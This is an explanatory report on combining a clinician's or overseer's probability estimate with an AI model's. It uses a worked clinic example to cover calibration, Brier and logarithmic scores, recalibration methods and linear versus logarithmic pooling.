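# Combining a human overseer's probability with an AI model's in high-stakes decisions

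## Two probabilities and one decision

In many high-stakes decisions, a person and an AI model each estimate the probability of the same event, and someone has to act on both estimates. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier may estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, or an engineer and a monitoring model may estimate the chance that an AI agent's plan is unsafe to run. Statisticians study how to combine such estimates under names such as opinion pooling, and psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how much weight an expert's estimate deserves once a good formula exists. Below, "source" means either the person or the model.

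This report uses one invented case throughout. A disease affects 5% of the patients who come to a clinic with certain symptoms (the base rate). A clinician examines one such patient and puts the probability of disease at 2%. A model that processes the patient's scan and records outputs 30%. The clinic performs a biopsy when the probability is above 10%, a threshold that depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed disease. The patient goes home if the clinic uses the clinician's probability and has a biopsy if it uses the model's. Averaging doesn't settle the decision either, because an equal-weight average of the two probabilities is 16%, while an equal-weight average of their log odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

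### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when p is 50%, negative when p is lower and positive when p is higher.

| | Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| Base rate | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
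| Biopsy threshold | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Model | 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |

The log odds scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add on it. Suppose a blood marker is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, finding it multiplies the odds of illness by four, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds. This raises the probability of illness from the base rate of 5% to about 17%. A second, independent marker of the same strength adds another 1.39 and raises the probability to about 46%, an increase more than twice as large in percentage points as the first.

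In the running case, the clinician's probability is 3 percentage points below the base rate and the model's is 25 points above it, so her shift looks tiny by comparison. In log odds, the shifts are 0.95 and 2.10. The model's is still larger, but the clinician's examination has cut the odds of disease by about 60%, which is meaningful evidence if she is a good diagnostician.

### What makes a probability good

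A source is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. The two sources in the running case can both be calibrated even though they give the same patient different probabilities. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups, where the probability for a case should equal the average rate in that case's group. The clinician and the model sort patients differently, so the same patient belongs to two groups, whose rates can differ.

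Suppose that out of 10,000 patients, the clinician gives 2% to 5,000, of whom 100 are ill, and the model gives 30% to 500, of whom 150 are ill. Both sources are calibrated at those values. If 100 patients received both figures, anywhere from none to all of them could be ill, and both sources would still be calibrated. So calibration alone puts no limits on the rate the clinic needs. To narrow it down, the clinic needs past cases with the same pair of figures, or some assumption about how the two sources' evidence and errors overlap.

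Calibration is also easy to achieve. If 5% of patients are ill, a source that assigns 5% to every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor choose whom to biopsy. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event occurs. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A model without predictive ability has an AUROC of 0.5 (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*).

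A source can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking patients well but giving them the wrong probabilities. For example, a model might sort 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, into a high-risk group of 100, which contains 30 of the ill, and a low-risk group of 900. If it assigns 30% to the high-risk group and 2.2% to the low-risk group, it is calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.76. If it instead assigns 60% and 12%, it is badly calibrated. Its AUROC is still 0.76 because the ranking is unchanged, but every patient is now above the 10% threshold, so the clinic performs 1,000 biopsies instead of 100.

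One measure of overall quality is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. The calibrated model in the example scores 0.041, the constant 5% scores 0.0475, and the badly calibrated model scores 0.058, worse than the constant, which cannot tell patients apart. The score means little without the base rate, since a constant forecast at the base rate earns 0.0475 when 5% of patients are ill and 0.25 when half are. Because the score combines calibration and discrimination, a good result can also hide a weakness in one of them. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns that the Brier score may favour a miscalibrated model with good discrimination over a better calibrated one with average discrimination. In the example, a model that assigned 45% to the high-risk group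 instead of 30% would score 0.043, still better than the perfectly calibrated constant. It is therefore common to report an AUROC next to the Brier score, a practice described in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026).

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the source gave to what happened, and lower is again better. If the patient in the running case is ill, the clinician's 2% scores 3.91 and the model's 30% scores 1.20. If the patient is healthy, the scores are 0.02 and 0.36. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.49 if the patient is ill, and 0.0004 and 0.09 if the patient is healthy. A single Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic score grows without limit as a source approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

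The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, so a source gets its best expected score by reporting the true rate. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) shows that for any such rule, the best single prediction for a group of cases with identical data is the rate of the outcome in that group. Proper rules can still rank two wrong probabilities differently. Suppose the clinician says 2% and the model says 30% for a group of patients, and 14% of them turn out to be ill. The clinician then does better on average on the Brier score, while the model does better on the logarithmic score. Only the model's figure leads to the right action, since 14% is above the threshold.

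### Three ways to combine

The first way is to pool the probabilities, which means the clinician and the model form theirs separately and a fixed rule combines them into one. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a project that identified supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications of telescope images with those of a neural network.

Routing sends each case to one source and uses that source's answer. In the running case, the patient's final probability is either 2% or 30%, never a value in between. Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model handling posts that obviously break the rules and passing ambiguous ones to people. Routing saves labour because nobody has to look at the cases that go to the model, but it requires a way to tell in advance which source is likely to be right.

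In the third arrangement, assistance, the clinician sees the model's 30% and then makes the final judgement herself. The legal paper *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* gives the example of a skin cancer tool that classifies a lesion as benign or malignant. The health professional looks at the image and the classification, and can reject the tool's suggestion.

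Most deployed systems appear to use assistance. Nalisnick and colleagues call it "by far the most popular workflow", though that is their judgment of the field and not a count of installed products. Assistance is likely popular in part because it leaves responsibility with the professional and requires no record of her past estimates. But the clinician may never form a probability of her own, so assistance often leaves only one number where pooling would have two. If she sees the model's 30% and then writes down 12%, nobody can tell from the chart whether she would have written 2% or 11% without the model.

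### Two meanings of success

A combination can be judged by whether it beats the human alone, or by whether it beats whichever of the human and the model does better alone on the same cases. Meeting the second standard is called complementarity. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) express complementarity as two inequalities, which require the final decision to be right more often than the human's judgement and more often than the algorithm's. They call the first condition alone "human augmentation".

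A system can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. The invented example below counts right and wrong answers over 1,000 cases where a human decides after seeing a model's output.

| Human alone | Model alone | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 740 | 740 |
| wrong | right | 160 | 80 |
| right | wrong | 60 | 40 |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | 0 |

The human alone is right in 800 cases, the model alone in 900, and the assisted human in 860. A hospital that compared its doctors with and without the tool would report a gain of six percentage points, but following the model every time would have gained ten. The assisted human corrected 40 of the model's errors but overrode it in 80 cases where it was right. Someone who always knew which source to trust would have been right in 960 cases.

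Experiments show the same pattern on average. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average performances in standard deviations. Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the human or the AI, whichever was better alone, by 0.35. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly older, non-generative systems and almost entirely different studies. It found a gain of 0.64 over humans alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

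These averages are a poor guide to any one clinic. Results varied a great deal between experiments, some of the tasks were creative work, and the few studies that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest. Picking the better of two measured performances after the fact also slightly overstates how good it is. Still, the sign of the second comparison was the same in two nearly separate bodies of evidence. In the 2026 data, combinations beat humans by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger than the human, but not where the human was stronger. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the first comparison, because gains over the human are largest where using the model alone is a serious alternative.

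Which standard matters depends on the alternatives. If law or professional duty requires a human decision, a combination that beats the human alone is an improvement. If an organisation could rely on either the human or the model alone, the fair test is whether the combination beats the better of the two. The rest of this report applies that test. Acceptance may also matter. Mellers, Lu and McCoy hypothesise in *Predicting the future with humans and AI* that people will resist a hybrid of human and algorithmic predictions less than an algorithm alone.

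### The older debate: clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked an earlier version of this question: does a clinician or a statistical formula predict better from the same data about a person? *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did as well or better in all of the roughly 20 comparisons he had, even though the clinicians in several studies had extra information. A larger meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Of its 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly even. A study counted as favouring one side if the margin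 was clear, such as 60% correct against 50%. The 8 studies that favoured the clinician had no obvious feature in common.

Recht argues that this result is nearly guaranteed by the setup. If there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable and judges score predictions by their average, then the best prediction for each group of similar cases is the group's past rate, provided the future resembles the past. A formula is designed to compute that rate. A person can beat it mainly by knowing something that the data lack. In Meehl's famous example, an actuarial table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the probability to nearly zero. In the running case, the clinician's 2% should pull the model's 30% down if she has noticed something of this sort, and much less if she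 has only read the same scan less accurately.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes know a decisive fact that the model lacks, as in his broken-leg example, but he replied that someone should check how often they are right when they claim to. Campagner and colleagues formalize the idea as a condition that the human is sometimes right where the algorithm is wrong, both when the disease is present and when it is absent. The example of 1,000 cases contains 60 such cases, yet the assisted human still did worse than the model. Broken-leg knowledge is therefore not enough if the person also overrides the model when she has none.

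Clinicians often replied to Meehl that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl dismissed this as a compromise that avoids the practical question of how to combine the facts about one individual into one prediction. Pooling answers that question. Grove and Meehl count any procedure that gives precisely reproducible predictions as mechanical, so a fixed rule for combining 2% with 30% is mechanical, even with the clinician's judgement as one of its inputs.

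## Collecting and calibrating the two probabilities

The clinic can combine the clinician's 2% with the model's 30% only if both figures refer to the same event and the clinician formed hers without seeing the model's. It also needs to know how often patients given similar figures turn out to be ill. The clinic can define the event, record the clinician's probability, run the model, and then correct each figure using past cases with known outcomes.

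### Fixing the question

The question "Does this patient have the disease?" is too loose. The clinician may mean disease that a biopsy would find today, while a model trained on medical records may predict whether a diagnosis will appear in the chart within five years. It is better to ask whether a biopsy or follow-up will confirm the disease within 12 months. This time limit also sets how long the clinic should follow the patients it sends home, whose outcomes it would otherwise never learn. When the question is whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe, "unsafe" also needs a specific definition, such as that the plan would delete files outside the project folder.

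The clinic should also set a cutoff time for the evidence and record what information each source had before it. The two sources don't need the same information, and it often helps if theirs differs. But the model shouldn't read chart entries from after the cutoff, such as a biopsy order, which would reveal that somebody already suspected the disease. It also shouldn't read a note containing the clinician's 2%, because the two estimates would no longer be separate.

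### Asking the clinician

The clinician should give her probability before she sees the model's, and the software should store it in a field that she can't edit later. If the model's 30% changes her mind, she enters her new figure in a second field. Without the first field, the clinic would have no unaided estimates to compare with outcomes. Giving her own probability first may also improve her final judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that requiring an initial decision before showing AI advice can reduce over-reliance, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this in the oversight of AI.

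The clinician should give a number, because words like "probably" can convey a wide range of probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), crowdworkers read hedged answers from a language model and gave the lowest and highest probability that each one conveyed. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. The clinic therefore couldn't tell from "unlikely" which side of its 10% threshold she is on. The scale also needs small steps near zero. Steps of ten points would force her to choose between 0% and 10%, and 0% has log odds of minus infinity, which no amount of other evidence can change. Options such as "1 in 50" and "1 in 20" work better for rare events.

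Some studies use coarse levels instead. Shi and colleagues asked raters for their confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". This is quick, but converting a level into a probability requires counting outcomes. If 3% of the patients a clinician was "fairly confident" were healthy turn out to be ill, that level corresponds to a 3% probability of illness.

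People also need practice, because they are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues don't assume that they can. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, with feedback on the first 100 cells. In the final test, their Brier score determined their chance of a $4 bonus, which gave them a reason to report what they believed. The researchers also told them that half the cells were cancerous, so they didn't have to guess the base rate.

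If several clinicians can assess each patient, the clinic should average their separate estimates. In a fact-checking task, Jain and colleagues found that individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority vote of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. Unlike a vote, an average of numeric probabilities also reflects how sure each rater was.

### Getting a probability from a language model

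A classifier built for one disease outputs a probability directly. There are several ways to get a probability from a general language model, most of which measure confidence that the model's answer is right. This confidence is easy to convert for a yes-or-no question, since 80% confidence in "no disease" means a 20% probability of disease.

**Stated confidence.** The simplest way to get a model's probability is to ask for it. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) lists typical wordings, such as asking for an answer with a confidence level from 0 to 100%, or for three guesses with a probability for each. This works with any model, but the quality of the stated probabilities varies widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and got Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367, where lower is better.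 Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Stated confidence can be too high or too low, depending on the model. In an audit by Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98% stated confidence on a chart-reading quiz and was right 97% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but averaged only 89% confidence, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% confidence and was right 84% of the time. Lowering every model's stated confidence by the same amount would therefore improve Gemini's calibration but worsen Fable's.

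A model's probability estimates on hard tasks can be far off and still be useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. Its average estimate on the 87 valid ones was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Some of the gap probably arose because selecting only high estimates favours problems that the model overrated. The estimates still had some value for ranking the problems, as the model solved 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

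Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence also matter. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tried three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models, and the resulting confidence rankings barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. In 27% of those cases, the same model passed on the question when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Under that scoring, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should answer.

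**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns 0.24 to "yes" and 0.56 to "no", dividing 0.24 by the sum of the two gives a 30% probability of "yes". Terranova and colleagues found this method the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, ahead of agreement between samples and hedging words, with numbers stated by the model last. But many commercial providers don't expose token probabilities. Instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to follow requests, made token probabilities less well calibrated and stated confidence better calibrated.

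**Agreement between samples.** Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Jain and colleagues drew 50 samples from a fact-checking model and used the share that agreed with the most common verdict as a confidence estimate, which was fairly well calibrated. This method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. An exploratory check on newer Claude models showed similar overconfidence. Step-by-step reasoning may add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem coincided more often when reasoning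 was on.

Agreement between samples is also a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of disease, a model that always picks the more likely answer will output "no" in every sample, which gives an estimate of zero. Asking the model for a probability in each sample and averaging the results avoids this.

**Entropy of sampled answers.** Two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a procedure that draws five answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes −Σ p ln p over the groups' shares. The result is 0 if all five answers agree and 0.95 if they split three, one and one. Entropy measures spread, so the clinic would still need past cases to turn it into a probability. It also misses mistakes that the model repeats across samples. On questions about common misconceptions,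 it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence of three models answering forecasting questions. Probes require access to the model's internals and a set of past answers marked right or wrong, and they may not work on new kinds of questions. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained an ordinary probe on trivia for a small Gemma model. Its AUROC was 0.77 on new trivia but 0.54 on questions about obscure entities. They raised the AUROC on obscure entities to 0.65 by adding "True" or "False"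 to each answer and training the probe to detect whether the label fit, so that cues like answer length no longer helped. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports that probes using only the question also worked on most other datasets but failed on arithmetic.

### Recalibrating each source

Whichever method the clinic uses, it should compare the model's figures with outcomes in past cases that the model didn't see in training. It should also compare the clinician's logged estimates with outcomes. Suppose a monitoring model estimates the probability that AI agents' plans are unsafe, and engineers later determine which plans were. Of 100 plans that the monitor rated 95% likely to be unsafe, 80 were unsafe, as were 40 of the 100 that it rated 50% likely.

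Temperature scaling divides the log odds by one number, T, chosen to give the best logarithmic score on the past cases. The log odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of the observed rate, 80%, are 1.39, so T is 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1. A new probability of 95% becomes 80%. But 50% stays at 50%, even though the observed rate was 40%, because its log odds are zero whatever T is.

Platt scaling adds a constant. It fits a logistic regression in which

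corrected log odds = a + b × (original log odds).

The 50% group has log odds of 0 and an observed rate of 40%, so a = −0.41. The 95% group has log odds of 2.94, which must come down to 1.39, so b = (1.39 + 0.41)/2.94, or 0.61. With more than two groups, the line won't pass through every observed rate, and software finds the a and b with the best logarithmic score. *Before the Clinic* (2025) describes a and b, the calibration intercept and slope, as measures of systematic over- or under-confidence. A slope below 1 means the source's probabilities are too extreme.

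| Original probability | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 66% | 61% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 92% |

Isotonic regression uses no formula and assumes only that a higher original figure should never get a lower corrected one. It sorts the past cases by original figure and calculates the observed rate for each group. Wherever the rate falls as the figure rises, it merges the neighbouring groups. If the monitor also rated 100 plans at 70%, of which 55 were unsafe, and 100 at 80%, of which 51 were unsafe, isotonic regression would give both groups the merged rate of 53%. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data because it estimates many rates instead of one or two numbers.

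A shortage of data often limits calibration. If 80 out of 100 plans were unsafe, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. If the clinician gave 100 patients a 2% probability of illness and 2 of them were ill, the plausible range is about 0.6% to 7%, which is at least below the biopsy threshold. With so few records, the clinic should probably fit only a constant or a temperature for her, or fit one curve for several clinicians.

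Recalibration usually helps but isn't always enough. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports improvements from isotonic regression. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with AI, predictions of post-traumatic stress disorder still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.171 after recalibration. ECE is the average gap between predicted probability and observed rate across bins of cases with similar predictions, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a newer method, trained partly on human forecasts, did better than Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

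A correction also applies only to the setup that produced its data. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence after it solved logic problems, instead of before, raised its ECE from 0.34 to 0.47, though asking afterwards often helped in other cases. In one of Althoubi's models, answers whose tokens had a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. The clinic should therefore refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the reasoning setting changes.

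### Correcting for a different base rate

Even a well-calibrated model goes wrong if the disease is rarer where the clinic uses it than where somebody tested it. Suppose the model in the running case was calibrated at a specialist hospital where 20% of patients had the disease, and its raw output for our patient was 67%. That figure starts from the hospital's base rate, with odds of 1 to 4, while the clinic's base rate has odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the fix is to swap one starting point for the other:

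corrected log odds = original log odds − log odds of old base rate + log odds of new base rate.

Here this is 0.71 + 1.39 − 2.94 = −0.85, or a probability of 30%. Without the correction, the clinic would perform unnecessary biopsies on patients with raw outputs between 10% and about 35%, whose true risk is below the 10% threshold. A raw output of 10%, for example, corresponds to a true risk of only 2.3% at the clinic.

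People can need the same correction. If someone learned to give calibrated estimates on blood cells of which half were cancerous, their estimates would be far too high for a set in which only 5% are cancerous. An estimate of 80% would then correspond to a probability of 17%.

The formula assumes that ill patients look the same at the hospital and the clinic, and that healthy patients do too. This assumption fails if, for example, the hospital's patients have more advanced disease. A simple check is to compare the average corrected probability with the clinic's own rate of disease. If the two don't match, or if the patients clearly differ, the clinic should refit both a and b on local cases.

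### What good calibration can hide

Real confidence measures can come close to a constant forecast of the base rate, which is calibrated but useless. Ghosh and colleagues compared three such measures on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Resolution is how much the observed rates in different bins differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. The last row is calculated for a source that always gives 28%.

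| Source of the probability | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three measures, mainly because it stayed close to the base rate after recalibration. Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score. Choosing a method by ECE alone would therefore have selected stated confidence, the least informative of the three. The models were small and old, so this ranking may not hold for current ones.

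Recalibration can't repair this weakness, because it doesn't improve the ranking. Poorly calibrated probabilities are easier to fix when the ranking is good. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model's estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, while giving every conjecture a 10% probability would have scored 0.093 (lower is better). Recalibration could achieve the same improvement while keeping the model's ranking.

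A model that is well calibrated overall can also make large errors within subgroups. Suppose it gives 500 patients a 30% probability of illness and 150 of them are ill, as calibration requires. If 300 of the 500 are under 50 and only 15 of those are ill, their true risk is 5%, and the clinic is giving them needless biopsies. The other 200 have a risk of 68%. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with confidence scores. Rescaling lowered the ECE across all their data, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. The clinic should therefore check calibration by age, sex, scanner and anything else likely to matter, and fit a separate constant for any group with enough cases.

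It is also useful to group patients by the clinician's own probability. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a model assisting a person should be calibrated within groups defined by that person's confidence. In the running case, this again requires past patients with the same two probabilities. Few clinics will have many, but a regression on both probabilities can estimate the rate from similar cases.

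## Linear and logarithmic pooling

A clinic with too few past cases to fit a regression on both probabilities has to choose a formula in advance. The two standard formulas are a weighted average of the probabilities and a weighted average of the log odds. They lead to opposite decisions in the running case, so the clinic needs a reason to prefer one or to use neither.

### The two pools

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

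pooled probability = w × (clinician's probability) + (1 − w) × (model's probability).

Here w is the weight on the clinician, between 0 and 1. The logarithmic pool is the weighted average of the log odds:

pooled log odds = w × (clinician's log odds) + (1 − w) × (model's log odds).

With equal weights, the linear pool of 2% and 30% is 16%, so the patient would have a biopsy. The logarithmic pool averages the log odds, −3.89 and −0.85, to get −2.37. That corresponds to a probability of 8.6%, so the patient would go home.

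Another way to calculate the logarithmic pool is to use geometric means. The geometric mean of the two probabilities of disease is √(0.02 × 0.30), or 0.077, and that of the two probabilities of no disease is √(0.98 × 0.70), or 0.828. These add up to 0.906 rather than 1, so we divide each by their sum, which again gives 8.6% for disease. This method also works when there are more than two possible outcomes.

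The weights express how much the clinic trusts each source, and a clinic with enough data can learn them from past cases. In the running case, the linear pool exceeds the threshold when the model's weight is above 29%, and the logarithmic pool does so when the weight is above 56%. The choice of pool matters much less for moderate probabilities. If the sources gave 20% and 60%, equal weights would produce a linear pool of 40% and a logarithmic pool of 38%.

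### Adding up independent evidence

Any average of 2% and 30% lies between them, which makes sense if both are noisy readings of the same evidence. If each source has evidence that the other lacks, the clinic should use Bayes' rule to add up the evidence.

The clinician's examination multiplied the base-rate odds of 1 to 19 by 0.39, and the model's scan and records multiplied them by 8.1. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both factors apply, and the odds become 1/19 × 0.39 × 8.1, or 0.166. That is a probability of about 14%, above the threshold. On the log odds scale, the same calculation is

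combined log odds = clinician's log odds + model's log odds − base-rate log odds.

The subtraction is necessary because each source's probability already includes the base rate, which a plain sum would count twice.

"Independent" here means that among ill patients, the clinician's findings don't help predict the model's output, and that the same is true among healthy patients. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for one disease. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, treating the tests as independent moves the probability too far.

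The independent-evidence formula and the logarithmic pool are two settings of one more general rule. It puts a weight on each source's shift from the base rate in log odds (−0.95 for the clinician and +2.10 for the model):

combined log odds = base-rate log odds + (weight × clinician's shift) + (weight × model's shift).

With a weight of 1 on each shift, this is the independent-evidence formula. With a weight of ½ on each, the base rate cancels out and the result is the logarithmic pool. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) explains that weights summing to one assume the sources are fully redundant and tend to give cautious probabilities, while weights of 1 each assume the sources are independent and can give overconfident ones. A clinician and a model usually share some evidence, so their weights should fall between these two settings.

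### How the pools behave

One advantage of the linear pool is that an event's pooled probability doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the disease has two subtypes. The clinician gives each a probability of 1%, and the model gives 29% to subtype A and 1% to subtype B, so the totals are still 2% and 30%. The linear pool gives 15% to A and 1% to B, for the same total of 16% as before. The logarithmic pool gives the two subtypes a total of 7.2%, but 8.6% if the clinic merges them before pooling. With the logarithmic pool, a team that lists five ways an AI agent's plan could be unsafe would therefore get a different probability of "unsafe" from a team that lists one. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, cite a proof that with more than two outcomes, only the linear pool both returns the sources' shared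 probability when they agree and bases the pooled probability of an event only on the sources' probabilities for that event.

The logarithmic pool can also be the better choice when there are several outcomes. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which one source assigns three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and the other assigns them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Each source has apparently found strong evidence against a different outcome, which leaves the third. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome about 95%, but the linear pool gives it only 50%.

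The logarithmic pool's best-known property is external Bayesianity: updating on new evidence gives the same answer before or after pooling. Suppose a lab finds the blood marker, which multiplies the patient's odds of disease by four. If each source updates on this result, the clinician's 2% becomes 7.5%, the model's 30% becomes 63%, and their logarithmic pool is 27%. Updating the original pool of 8.6% also gives 27%. The linear pool gives 35% if the sources update first and 43% if the clinic updates the pooled 16%. With linear pooling, two identical patients could therefore get different probabilities because their lab results arrived at different times. External Bayesianity requires the weights to sum to one. If each source had a weight of 1, a marker that both had already taken into account would count twice.

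The linear pool's inconsistency is partly justified, because the marker is also evidence about which source to trust. Suppose 40% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have the marker. The chance of finding it was then 19% on the model's figure and 10.6% on the clinician's, so finding it should increase trust in the model. If the clinic raises the model's weight from 50% to 64%, in proportion to those chances, updating the sources before pooling gives 43%, the same as pooling first. External Bayesianity is therefore most attractive when new evidence reveals little about the quality of the sources.

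The pools also treat probabilities near zero very differently. If the clinician gave 0.01% instead of 2%, the linear pool would be 15% and the logarithmic pool 0.65%. If she gave one in a million, the linear pool would still be 15%, while the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.07%.

The choice of pool determines whether one source can overrule the other. With equal weights and a model output of 30%, the linear pool is at least 15% no matter what the clinician reports. She couldn't prevent the biopsy even if she knew that the scan belonged to another patient, a decisive fact like the one in Meehl's broken-leg example. Under the logarithmic pool, she can prevent it by reporting any probability below 2.8%. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that taking confident figures seriously is sensible when the sources are calibrated, since a calibrated source needs strong evidence to report 0.1%. But if one source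 gives a very low probability to an outcome that then occurs, the logarithmic pool usually does too, and it gets a very bad logarithmic score.

### Pools and scoring rules

Each pool corresponds to a scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden define a pool for every proper scoring rule using the gap between the score a source gets if the patient is ill and the score it gets if the patient is healthy. The pooled probability is the one whose gap is the weighted average of the sources' gaps. Under the Brier score, the gap for a probability p of illness is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, so averaging the gaps amounts to averaging probabilities, which gives the linear pool. Under the logarithmic score, the gap is −ln p + ln(1 − p), which is the log odds with the sign reversed, so averaging the gaps amounts to averaging log odds, which gives the logarithmic pool.

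A pool built this way provably scores at least as well as the weighted average of its sources' scores, whatever the outcome. The table shows this for the running case, using the Brier score for the linear pool and the logarithmic score for the logarithmic pool. Lower is better for both.

| | Brier, if ill | Brier, if healthy | Logarithmic, if ill | Logarithmic, if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (2%) | 0.960 | 0.000 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
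| Model (30%) | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Average of their scores | 0.725 | 0.045 | 2.56 | 0.19 |
| Pool (16% or 8.6%) | 0.706 | 0.026 | 2.46 | 0.09 |

The linear pool improves on the average Brier score by about 0.02 whether or not the patient is ill, and the logarithmic pool improves on the average logarithmic score by about 0.10. No other probability can guarantee a larger improvement. The clinic therefore does better by pooling than by choosing a source by coin toss.

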